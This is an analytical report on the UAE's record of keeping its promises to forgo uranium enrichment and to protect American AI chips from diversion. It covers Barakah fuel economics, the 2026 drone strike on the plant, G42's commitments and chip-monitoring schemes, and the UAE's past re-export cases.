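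Losing Russia would create a different problem. The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU). Rothwell (2009), in *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment*, put the need at about 120,000 SWU a year for each gigawatt of reactor capacity. Barakah has 5.6 gigawatts:

5.6 × 120,000 = 672,000 SWU a year

If Tenex still provides half of that, ENEC would have to find about 336,000 SWU elsewhere. That is only 8 percent of the roughly 4.3 million SWU that Urenco's New Mexico plant produces each year, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity*. But other buyers also want to replace Russian supplies. The United States has banned imports of Russian uranium, and the government's power to grant exceptions ends on 1 January 2028. Power Magazine reports that the American market could face a shortage in the late 2020s and early 2030s. The UAE could probably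 replace Tenex at a higher price.

If every supplier stopped deliveries, the UAE would eventually lose a quarter of its electricity. An enrichment plant of its own would not prevent this, because the country would still need uranium, conversion and fuel assemblies from abroad. Nor could a new plant quickly replace Russian supplies if they were cut off. Urenco has decades of experience and is expanding an existing site, yet it expects to start building in 2029, produce its first enriched uranium in 2032 and finish in 2036.

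### What giving up enrichment cost

Large enrichment plants are cheaper to run, per unit, than small ones. Rothwell estimated the difference from plants that companies were building or planning in the United States, France and Brazil. In the resulting formula, doubling a plant's size raises its construction cost by about 70 percent and its workforce by about 35 percent. Applied to a plant just big enough for Barakah, the formula gives these figures, in 2008 dollars:

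| Item | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and maintenance | 7.4 percent of $790 million | $59 million |
| Staff | About 160 people at $120,000 each | $19 million |
| Electricity | 672,000 SWU × 62.3 kWh × $0.053 | $2 million |
| Total | | $80 million |

Dividing $80 million by 672,000 gives a cost of about $120 per SWU.

At the 2008 market price of about $160, buying the enrichment abroad would cost the UAE $107 million a year, $27 million more than doing it at home. But Rothwell considered that price artificially high because old American and French plants that used huge amounts of electricity were setting it. He expected it to fall to about $100 as centrifuges replaced those plants. At $100, buying abroad would cost $67 million a year, $13 million less than enriching at home.

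The same formula shows how large a plant would have to be to compete at different prices:

| Plant capacity, SWU a year | Barakah-size reactors it could supply | Cost per SWU, 2008 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 672,000 | 4 | $120 |
| 1.2 million | 7 | $100 |
| 3 million | 18 | $77 |

At a price of $100, the UAE would have needed about seven reactors for its own plant to break even, but at $160 two would have been enough.

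These numbers are rough. Rothwell warned of errors of 10 to 20 percent, and the formula is based on five plants, of which only Brazil's is small. It also assumes that the plant always runs at full capacity and is financed at a low interest rate. It leaves out the cost of developing centrifuges, which the UAE would have had to pay unless a foreign company agreed to supply them. Construction has also become more expensive. Urenco has invested about $5 billion in its New Mexico plant. Scaling that down with Rothwell's formula gives about $1.2 billion for a plant to serve Barakah.

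Even so, little money was at stake. On these figures, a domestic plant would have saved or lost the UAE a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while the 2012 fuel contracts averaged $200 million a year and the reactor order was worth $20 billion. Keeping the promise cost the UAE little, and breaking it could have endangered a quarter of the country's electricity. Most governments would have done the same, so the years of compliance since the first reactor started up are weak evidence of whether the UAE would keep an expensive promise.

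The calculation leaves out the military value of enrichment. An enrichment plant big enough to supply Barakah would have far more capacity than a small bomb programme needs, and merely owning it would make neighbours more cautious. The UAE gave up that option too, which may have been worth little to its leaders while they felt safe under American protection but became more valuable in 2026.

### Threats and a drone strike

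The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran and its allies responded with missiles and drones against the Gulf states. In March, President Trump threatened to strike Iran's power stations. According to WSB-TV, Iran's Revolutionary Guard answered that it would hit plants supplying American bases and infrastructure in which Americans held shares. The Fars news agency, which is close to the Guard, then published a list of power and desalination plants in the region that included Barakah. Arab Times' *Iran Threatens Mideast Electricity and Desalination Plants* (2026) described the list as an indirect warning.

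On 17 May, three drones crossed the UAE's western border. Air defences shot down two, and the third hit an electrical generator outside Barakah's inner perimeter and started a fire. Nobody was hurt and radiation levels stayed normal, but unit 3 lost its outside power supply and emergency diesel generators ran for about 24 hours. A reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel even after it shuts down, so a longer loss of power can lead to a meltdown. The Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026) calls this the first known case of a military attack cutting off outside power to an operating commercial reactor.

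The UAE's nuclear regulator said that day that "all units are operating as normal" (Gambrell and Magdy, 2026, *Drone attack starts fire at UAE nuclear power plant*). That was too reassuring, because one reactor was on emergency power. Two days later, the UAE's representative told the UN Security Council that Barakah was safe, stable and operational, and called the attack a "red line" (United Nations, *Disaster Narrowly Averted in United Arab Emirates*).

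Nobody claimed responsibility. Emirati officials said the drones had come from Iraq, which suggests that Iran-backed militias launched them, but no independent investigation has confirmed this. The threats resumed in the summer. Officials told AFP that Iran had warned its neighbours it would "black out" the whole region if the United States struck Iranian power plants, according to CNA's *Iran threatened to 'black out' Gulf if US hit power plants* (2026).

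At the UAE's request, six IAEA experts spent eight days in the country and visited the damaged areas. In October the agency praised the quick restoration of power and recommended making the plant's critical infrastructure more resilient. Inviting outsiders in after an attack is a good sign, but the team was checking safety and emergency planning, not looking for undeclared nuclear work. The war's effect on safeguards inspections in the UAE will be clearer when the IAEA publishes its conclusions for 2026.

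The UAE has announced no change to its enrichment policy since the strike. This is better evidence of commitment than its compliance in quieter years, because the country now has a stronger reason to want a deterrent. The evidence is still limited, since only about half a year has passed and a government that had begun to reconsider might not say so.

The attack also gave the UAE reasons to keep the ban. Domestically made fuel would not have helped a reactor that had lost outside power. An enrichment plant would have been another tempting target, since the United States and Israel had bombed Iran's enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. Barakah's purely civil purpose also made the strike easy to condemn. At the Security Council meeting, Russia and China both criticised attacks on peaceful nuclear sites, even though they blamed the United States and Israel for the wider war.

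### More reactors and investments abroad

Abu Dhabi has built four of the ten reactors it had in mind in 2008. ENEC has been assessing proposals for large reactors, small modular reactors (factory-made units with a lower output) and more experimental designs, according to TRENDS MENA. It has also signed an agreement with the American company Westinghouse to speed up deployment of its AP1000, a large reactor (World Nuclear News' *ENEC signs collaboration deals with Korea, USA*).

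Much of ENEC's interest is in projects abroad. Its memorandum with the South Korean builder Samsung C&T covers restarting closed reactors in the United States, investing in American nuclear service and equipment companies, and helping to finance a plant in Romania. It also covers small reactors in the UAE. World Nuclear News' *ENEC and Samsung C&T to collaborate on global nuclear projects* describes these as possibilities for the two companies to explore.

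None of these plans conflicts with the ban. Article 7 allows any number of power reactors in the UAE, as long as their fuel comes from abroad. Some advanced designs need uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, which the agreement would also allow the United States to supply. But this fuel would be harder to buy. Urenco is still building Europe's first commercial plant for it, so the UAE would depend on fewer suppliers than it does now.

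More reactors would also weaken the economic case against domestic enrichment. A second plant the size of Barakah would double the UAE's enrichment needs to about 1.34 million SWU a year, above the 1.2 million at which a domestic enrichment plant would break even at a price of $100 per SWU. That would be a harder test of Feingold's prediction than any so far.

The UAE has no known stake in an enrichment plant abroad, though Article 7 would permit one. By Rothwell's figures, enrichment costs about $77 per SWU at a plant producing 3 million SWU a year and $100 or more at a smaller one, so a share in a large foreign plant would give the UAE cheaper enrichment than a smaller plant at home.

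## What the UAE has promised about American AI chips

The UAE is building a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, nearly as much as the Barakah plant can produce. The campus will run mainly on American chips, and the United States decides who may buy them.

An AI chip is a processor that does many calculations at once. Companies link thousands of them to train AI models and run the models for customers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the restrictions to the UAE and other countries, fearing that China might get the chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune (2025).

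Chips can be diverted in two ways. Someone can ship them to a buyer Washington did not approve, or leave them in place and let that buyer use them over the internet. Guarding the hardware does not prevent the second kind of diversion, as *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out.

The UAE government has made some of the promises meant to prevent diversion, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, has made the others. G42 is close to the state because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. But its promises do not bind other Emirati companies.

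| Date | Promise | Who promised whom | Legal form | Text public? | If broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Drop Chinese equipment and holdings | G42, to American officials and partners | Company policy | Statements only | No set penalty |
| April 2024 | Security standards around Microsoft's investment | G42 and Microsoft, with assurances to both governments | Agreement described as binding | No | Penalties not public |
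| May 2025 | Protect US technology, align security rules, match investment | UAE government, to the US government | Signed framework | Summary only | No published penalty |
| November 2025 | Meet security and reporting conditions | G42, to the US Commerce Department | Conditions on an export approval | No | Commerce can withdraw the approval |
| January 2026 | Cooperate on technology supply chains | UAE government, to the other members of Pax Silica | Political declaration | Yes | No known penalty |
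| February 2026 | Let American officials see how G42 uses its chips | G42, to the US government | Voluntary undertaking | Announcement only | No set penalty |

### Dropping Chinese suppliers

G42 used to buy servers and other equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company that Washington has blacklisted. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out these purchases, according to Fortune (2023). A senior G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had sold its stakes in the Chinese firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor the month before. In February 2024 G42's investment arm said it had sold all its holdings in China. But they were later reported to have gone to another Abu Dhabi fund, which raises doubts about how much changed.

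G42 also stopped buying Huawei equipment and began removing what it had. Its representatives told CSIS that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one conceded that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value.

The public evidence for this promise is company statements, not a contract with the US government. If G42 bought Huawei servers again, it would probably lose American partners and chips, but no published text specifies that penalty. The promise also does not cover the rest of the country. For example, the state-owned telecoms company e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei in February 2024, two months before Microsoft invested in G42.

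### The agreement around Microsoft's investment

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" that, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

The embassy says only that the companies developed the agreement "in close consultation with both governments", though the name suggests a treaty. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft described it as a binding agreement with the two governments. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether either government could enforce it or what G42 would owe for a breach.

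TNW also reports that the deal gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology. This is a meaningful check because Microsoft has the expertise to understand what it finds and wants to protect its standing in Washington. But Microsoft is not a neutral inspector, since it owns part of G42 and does business with the company.

### The May 2025 partnership

The UAE and the US signed an AI agreement on 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), which the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs and the US Department of Commerce both released, has four short paragraphs. It refers to "a set of joint commitments" on protecting technology but does not list them.

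Most public information about what the UAE promised comes from American press releases. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE agreed to align its national security regulations further with American ones and to protect American technology against diversion. It also agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) adds that the two governments would strengthen checks on customers' identities and reserve the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

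The investment promise is the easiest of these to measure. If the UAE completes its 5-gigawatt campus, it will have to support at least 5 gigawatts in the United States. But "invest in" could include a small stake in a data centre that someone else would have built anyway, and the White House gave no deadline. The promise to align regulations is even vaguer, because the public texts do not specify which regulations it covers or who decides when the two systems match.

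The public texts also don't specify a duration, a procedure for resolving disputes or a penalty for a breach. Washington could respond to a breach by refusing to approve more chips, but it could have done that without an agreement.

They also don't specify how many chips the UAE will get. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, and noted that the official American statements did not mention greater access. The Congressional Research Service (2025) described the figure as an announced Emirati plan for 2025 to 2027. Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* mentions a possible extension to 2030. G42 would reportedly receive a fifth of the chips, and the rest would presumably go to American companies operating in the UAE.

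### Conditions on G42's first large order

American companies received approval first. In October 2025 Washington cleared exports to the UAE for firms such as Oracle, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States in return, but it left G42 out. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the company's efforts to win approval.

On 19 November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export-control agency, would monitor whether G42 met them.

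These conditions probably have more legal force than the other promises, because breaking them can violate American law and BIS can withdraw an export approval. But they are not public. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman urged the department to publish the requirements so that companies would know what standard to meet.

Soliman also estimated that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the planned campus's capacity. Washington could therefore watch how G42 handled a small share of the chips before approving many more.

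Democrats in Congress have questioned Washington's motives for the approval. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* reports that an investment vehicle associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration.

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, rejected the suggestion that the UAE got its chips because of the purchase. He said the United States wanted to export them anyway. TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct. Still, the approval would be better evidence that G42's safeguards are sound if Commerce had published its reasons.

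### Equal treatment without a clause

Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, received the same allowance as G42 in the same announcement, with the same stated requirements. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) called the two companies regional rivals.

No published AI document contains an equal-terms clause, including the 2025 framework and the 2026 export rule that improved the UAE's status. One could exist in an unpublished document, but neither government has mentioned it. If Washington later approved a million chips for Humain and none for G42, the UAE could not cite a published right to see the Saudi terms or ask for the same.

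The lack of a clause can also help the UAE. Washington chose to make equal offers in November 2025, and it was free to give the UAE better treatment the following July.

### Joining Pax Silica

On 14 January 2026 the UAE signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a group led by the US State Department that works on supply chains for chips, computing power, minerals and energy. EnterpriseAM counted the UAE as the ninth member, after countries including Japan, South Korea, Israel and Qatar. Saudi Arabia was in early talks to join.

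The declaration is a political statement, so joining probably added little to the UAE's legal duties on chips. But it gave the UAE a reason to show other members that it could be trusted with the chips. Almheiri's *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a further statement at the group's second summit in June. The signatories agreed to explore exporting AI technology together and to widen access to computing power, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

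### How the Regulated Technology Environment is meant to work

The main safeguard for the chips is the Regulated Technology Environment, a set of physical, cyber and audit rules for approved UAE organisations that hold controlled American technology. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) promised regular audits, third-party validation and "active oversight by both nations' governments".

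The same name also refers to a product, which The Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation* describes as proprietary to Core42, G42's cloud company. So the ambassador was promising that approved Emirati organisations would follow a system that one of them owns.

Suppose a company in Dubai wants to rent chips in a G42 data centre to train an AI model. From the descriptions that G42 has published or given to Semafor, the process would go roughly as follows:

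1. G42 secures the building. It screens workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work there. It says it uses only Western hardware, and it keeps the computing network physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment, which hackers might otherwise use as a way in.
2. G42 screens the customer before granting access. It has not said how far it traces a company's ownership or which lists it checks.
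3. While the customer uses the chips, G42 monitors and logs activity. A sudden change in computing load might show that the customer is training a model large enough to raise security concerns.
4. Auditors check whether G42 followed the rules, and G42 reports to the US government as its export approval requires.

If the Dubai company is secretly working for a Chinese military contractor, protection depends mostly on the second step. Guards and encryption would not help, because the customer would be authorized. The logs might show an unusually large training run, but such a run can be legitimate, and someone would still need to find out who was behind it.

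The public descriptions do not include the outside auditors' names or how often they visit. Microsoft has audit rights under the 2024 deal, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told The National (2025) that an inspector could simply visit a data centre and "count the racks". Counting racks would show whether someone had removed a large number of chips, but not who was using the rest.

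### What the Common Operating Picture would add

On 23 February 2026, G42 proposed a way to monitor the use of American chips. Its "Common Operating Picture" would show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 said it would confirm the chips' location and use cryptography to track activity down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and produces.

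G42 has not published a technical design. Systems of this kind often have each machine sign its records with a secret key, so that an outsider can detect whether anyone changed them later. A signature does not prove that the original record was true. If G42 had accepted a false name from the customer in Dubai, the system would record every token under that name.

It is also unclear what American officials would see. Helberg told Congress that the system could give policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using the clusters improperly. The UAE Embassy promises a real-time view to "US partners", a term that could include companies as well as officials. G42 is more cautious in its announcement, offering regulators "structured engagement channels". A live feed that officials could search would be much more useful than a summary from G42, because they could look for problems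 that G42 had missed or preferred not to mention.

The system was still at an early stage in 2026. Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes the State Department as saying in the spring that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" it. The embassy calls it a pilot, but Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote in July as though it were already working. Helberg called it voluntary, so G42 could probably abandon it legally unless Commerce has made it a condition of an approval.

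### What outsiders have checked

The best public evidence from outside the companies comes from CSIS researchers, who in late 2024 visited a data centre that G42 ran with Microsoft. The companies told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence to the contrary. But the UAE Embassy had helped to arrange the trip, and a tour is much less thorough than an audit. The researchers also doubted whether commercial security would be enough against government hackers as AI becomes more powerful. The visit predated the current chip deals and the Common Operating Picture.

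Microsoft is a second source for the removal of Huawei equipment, having told CSIS that its staff watched G42 take some out. G42 therefore probably removed at least some of the equipment, though Microsoft wanted the partnership to succeed and its staff could vouch only for the sites they visited.

U.S. officials have recognized the Regulated Technology Environment, but no one has published an audit of it. G42 (2025) said the system had approval under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. Commerce did not mention it in its own statement announcing the chip exports. In March 2026 the State Department acknowledged G42's "progress" and called the environment "already operational", which is good evidence that it exists but little evidence of how well it catches dishonest customers.

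The information about G42's customer screening, its monitoring of computing loads and the token tracking comes from G42 and the embassy. BIS may have checked some of it privately.

The Senate Democrats object that G42 could write standards that suit its own interest in buying chips. This is a fair concern, but according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, G42 is building the environment to requirements that the two governments agreed. These include NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Publishing an independent assessment against that catalogue would answer much of the objection. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also argues that Washington still needs to formalise how it governs and oversees the Gulf deals.

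### From the working group to the first chips

Under the May 2025 framework, the two governments were to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress. Its first interagency meeting took place on 26 March 2026, about nine months after the deadline. The war with Iran had begun a month earlier, and the American side called its commitments "ironclad".

The American promise to keep giving the UAE access to chips was still conditional on "demonstrable security compliance", so Washington can end that access if it is not satisfied. The UAE repeated its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and both sides agreed to hold more technical talks on export controls and on making licensing more predictable.

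In May, Ambassador Al Otaiba announced the arrival of the first batch of advanced chips sent to the UAE under the 2025 partnership. The country already had some advanced American chips. In late 2024, the Biden administration had reportedly approved Nvidia H100 chips for a Microsoft-run facility there.

### What the A:5 designation changes

The United States improved the UAE's export-control status on 10 July 2026 with a rule that took effect the same day. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, which receives the most favourable licensing treatment, and out of two groups that face extra restrictions over missile technology and chemical and biological weapons.

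The United States still controls the same goods, but exporters can now use more exceptions to ship them without applying for a licence. Since July, for example, a company has been able to use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati trade fair. Another exception lets the UAE government and approved companies receive some military goods, satellites and equipment for oil production or nuclear power.

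Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* corrects some news reports that the rule had made such goods and advanced chips licence-free for the whole UAE. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) also stresses that access to AI chips depends on who receives them.

| Recipient in the UAE | Can it receive advanced AI chips without a licence? |
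|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | No, but BIS intends to review licence applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS adds them to the list |

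A company can apply to BIS to join the list, and the secretary of commerce must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The approvals do not override separate American bans on certain users and uses, such as weapons programmes.

The rule praises the UAE's export controls but does not require anyone to use the Regulated Technology Environment or the Common Operating Picture. BIS attached the November 2025 conditions to a particular approval, so they may not cover chips that G42 buys without a licence under the new rule, unless BIS has a separate arrangement with the company. The possible gap looks wider for the Emirati armed forces, which can now receive the chips without a licence and have made no public promise about how they will monitor them.

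Washington still has strong leverage over G42 because its approval ends automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. G42 executives held exploratory talks in September 2026 about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by TNW. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment and has announced no decision.

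### The state of the campus

G42 is building the campus on a 10-square-mile site and will operate it with American companies. The first large project there is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners. The plan in May 2025 was to have 200 megawatts running in 2026.

Emirati officials have since given a larger figure. Almheiri wrote in July that the first 500 megawatts would come online this year. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still put the first stage of Stargate UAE at 200 megawatts, with a start expected in 2026. The two figures may measure different things, since Stargate is only part of the campus.

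Even 500 megawatts would be only a tenth of the planned total, so G42 will need most of its chips after its current approval expires, unless American companies own the chips on the rest of the campus.

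## The UAE's record on diverted goods and on its AI promises so far

The UAE only has to refrain from certain activities to keep the nuclear ban, but its promises on AI chips also require it to stop others from passing the chips on or using them without approval. Its longest experience with this kind of enforcement comes from Dubai, where merchants import goods from around the world and re-export many of them.

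Some breaches are documented, because authorities seized the goods or someone admitted the facts. Others are only alleged by officials, named or unnamed, and outsiders cannot check their claims. There is little public evidence of any kind about the newest AI chips, and since few people are able to investigate, the lack of reported breaches is weaker evidence of compliance than it would otherwise be.

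### The Khan network in Dubai

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading scientist in Pakistan's nuclear programme, secretly sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Dubai was a key transfer point for his shipments, according to Blanchard and Kerr. President George W. Bush said in a February 2004 speech that Khan's deputy, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, used a Dubai computer company as a front and ordered centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. In 2003 American and British intelligence followed one shipment to Dubai and watched it move to a German-owned ship bound for Libya. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship and found centrifuge parts in containers listed as "used machine parts".

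The seizure makes this a documented case of diversion through the UAE, but it does not show that the Emirati government knew about it. Van Diepen told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in 2009 that the network's use of the UAE was well known. He also credited the Emirati government with helping to expose the network and shut it down by acting against companies and financial activity on its territory.

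The parts were for enriching uranium, an activity the UAE renounced a few years later. A government can keep its promise not to enrich while a trader in its port ships centrifuges to someone else, and customs officers can stop the trader only if they know which container to open.

### Re-exports to Iran

American officials also accused a string of companies in the UAE of supplying Iran, in some cases with dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses. Blanchard and Kerr list these actions among others:

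| Date | American action | Connection with the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Treasury sanctioned Oriental Oil Kish for "proliferation activities" | Based in the UAE and affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard |
| July 2008 | Prosecutors indicted two men over military aircraft parts | The men allegedly planned to export the parts to Iran through a UAE company |
| September 2008 | Prosecutors charged eight companies over dual-use exports to Iran | Five of the companies were in the UAE |
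| September 2008 | Treasury sanctioned Oasis Freight Agencies | Based in the UAE and affiliated with Iran's state shipping line |
| May 2009 | Treasury named several branches of Iran's Bank Melli in its sanctions | The branches were in the UAE |

A criminal charge or sanctions order is stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing because a named office is accountable for it. But it is still an accusation, and these accusations were against companies, not the Emirati state. The UAE was also only one of several routes for goods to reach Iran. By March 2009 the United States had sanctioned about 107 companies based outside the UAE under the same order, though not all for exports to Iran, and Iran had also bought dual-use goods through a network in Malaysia.

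### The 2007 law and its enforcement

The UAE adopted its export-control law under American pressure. In February 2007 the US Commerce Department proposed a new category, "Country Group C", for places where American goods were at risk of diversion. Exporters would have needed licences for more of the goods they sent there. The proposal named no country, but observers widely took the UAE to be the target. The UAE passed its law that August.

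Carrying out the law took much longer. In 2009 each emirate's authorities were still enforcing export controls while the UAE built a national office. A new federal committee met that May and reportedly discussed "creating a mechanism to implement the law", almost two years after the law passed. Senator Feingold asked the State Department whether the regulations were in place and the control office was fully staffed. The department answered that the UAE was enforcing the law but was still adding staff and working to complete the regulations.

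The UAE did act in some cases. In September 2008 Ambassador Al Otaiba wrote to the US commerce secretary that the UAE had intercepted six Iran-bound ships since June, some jointly with others, and closed dozens of companies. That was the UAE's own account, but Australian officials later confirmed a separate seizure in the summer of 2009, of arms on a ship heading for Iran. Van Diepen told the senators that the UAE had begun prosecuting people under the new law and had been "extremely cooperative" on specific shipments.

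This suggests that the UAE was better at acting on known cases than at running a system to find new ones itself. The chip promises depend heavily on such a system, because American officials cannot tip off the UAE about every data centre customer.

In 2021 the UAE replaced the 2007 law with a broader one on goods subject to non-proliferation controls. In July 2026 the Commerce Department, which had once considered treating the UAE as a diversion risk, gave the country the A:5 designation. The upgrade is evidence that American officials now think better of Emirati export controls, but weaker evidence of how well those controls work, since Washington also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to grant it.

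### Goods for Russia after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off sales of many electronics to Russia. The UAE did not join their sanctions, and Russian buyers found suppliers there. In March 2023 Elizabeth Rosenberg, an assistant secretary at the US Treasury, called the UAE a "country of focus". She said Emirati companies had sent Russia more than $5 million of export-controlled American goods in the second half of 2022, including semiconductors with battlefield uses.

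In November 2022 the US Treasury also sanctioned two air transport firms in the UAE, Success Aviation Services and i Jet Global, for helping to move Iranian drones to Russia. Biden administration officials singled out the UAE for letting Russia sidestep sanctions, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*.

The Russian trade is the closest parallel to chip diversion, because the goods included American semiconductors and it took place long after the UAE passed its export-control law. The sum Rosenberg gave was small, but a small sum can matter with AI chips. At an assumed $50,000 each, $5 million would buy 100 chips, about 0.3 percent of the 35,000 in G42's first large approval, so a leak on this scale could be easy to miss.

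The comparison is also unfair to the UAE in one respect, because the country has promised to protect American AI technology but had not promised to enforce Western sanctions on Russia. A trader who re-exported controlled American goods could therefore break American law without the Emirati government breaking a promise.

Senate Banking Democrats cite reports that the Emirati government itself has supplied weapons to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan's civil war. Members of Congress objected to a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE in May 2025 on these grounds. The UAE denies arming the group. If the reports are right, these transfers are more worrying than smuggling by private traders, because the government that would have to police the chips would itself have secretly passed on arms.

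### G42's break with China

American concern about G42 became public in November 2023, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies feared sensitive technology could reach China through the company. The Wire China, a news magazine, then used corporate records to trace further links between G42 and Chinese high-tech industries. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, replied that the company had safeguards to protect its data, according to The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations* (2023). About a week later, G42 said it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers because, as Xiao put it, "We cannot work with both sides" (Confino, *‘We cannot work with both sides’*, 2023).

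The announcement did not satisfy Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China. In January 2024 he asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42, writing that the company still had "active relationships with blacklisted entities", including Huawei. Space War reported that G42 "categorically" denied the alleged connections to the Chinese government and its military industry.

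Gallagher and G42 were partly talking about different things. G42 did have a commercial relationship with Huawei, as its promise to end it showed. Gallagher's broader claim about links to Chinese military companies and intelligence services remains an allegation, and G42's denial is no easier for outsiders to check.

Several sources with some access say that G42 did remove its Huawei equipment. Microsoft told the CSIS researchers this. In June 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called Microsoft's investment a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out, according to Fortune (2024).

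In 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Jonny Gannon, then a CIA officer, had first investigated G42's links with China and then helped Abu Dhabi meet American security demands, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. When intelligence turned up a possible problem, Gannon reportedly hinted at it quietly to Emirati officials so they could deal with it. NDTV adds that G42 later removed the Huawei equipment and tightened its compliance rules.

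If the story is accurate, G42 responded when Washington told it what was wrong, which is encouraging and resembles the UAE's earlier cooperation over Iranian shipments. But a company that receives hints may also learn which of its activities American intelligence can see. Its good behaviour in those areas would then be weak evidence about its other activities.

The sale of G42's Chinese investments is less convincing. The investments went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, according to a July 2024 Bloomberg report that the Senate Democrats cite. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also oversees Lunate. The Democrats say the move may have been meant to obscure G42's ties to Beijing.

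G42 technically kept its promise if it no longer owned the shares. The transfer might also have had some practical value, since a company that runs sensitive data centres should have fewer financial ties to Chinese technology firms. But the holdings stayed within the same man's business network, so the transfer did not show that Abu Dhabi's leaders had given up those ties. G42's promise did not cover other Emirati companies, and CSIS advised American officials to ask "tough questions" about what the UAE was doing to separate those companies from Chinese AI.

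Congressional staff had trouble asking such questions in person. In July 2024 Al Otaiba "personally intervened" to stop staff of the House committee on China from meeting G42 and Emirati officials, according to a congressional spokesperson quoted in The Hindu's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*. The UAE had no legal duty to receive the staff, whereas IAEA inspectors have a treaty right to enter. Still, the cancelled meetings fit poorly with the openness that G42 now offers, and they show that the UAE can refuse access when it depends on goodwill.

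### The missile software allegation

The most serious accusation against G42 emerged in October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that the company had given technology to Huawei, which passed it on to China's military. The technology reportedly included software that improved the flight of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. American officials believed it would let Chinese fighter jets fire on American ones from farther away. G42 denied ties to Huawei and Chinese missiles, according to EnterpriseAM's *This Morning* (2025).

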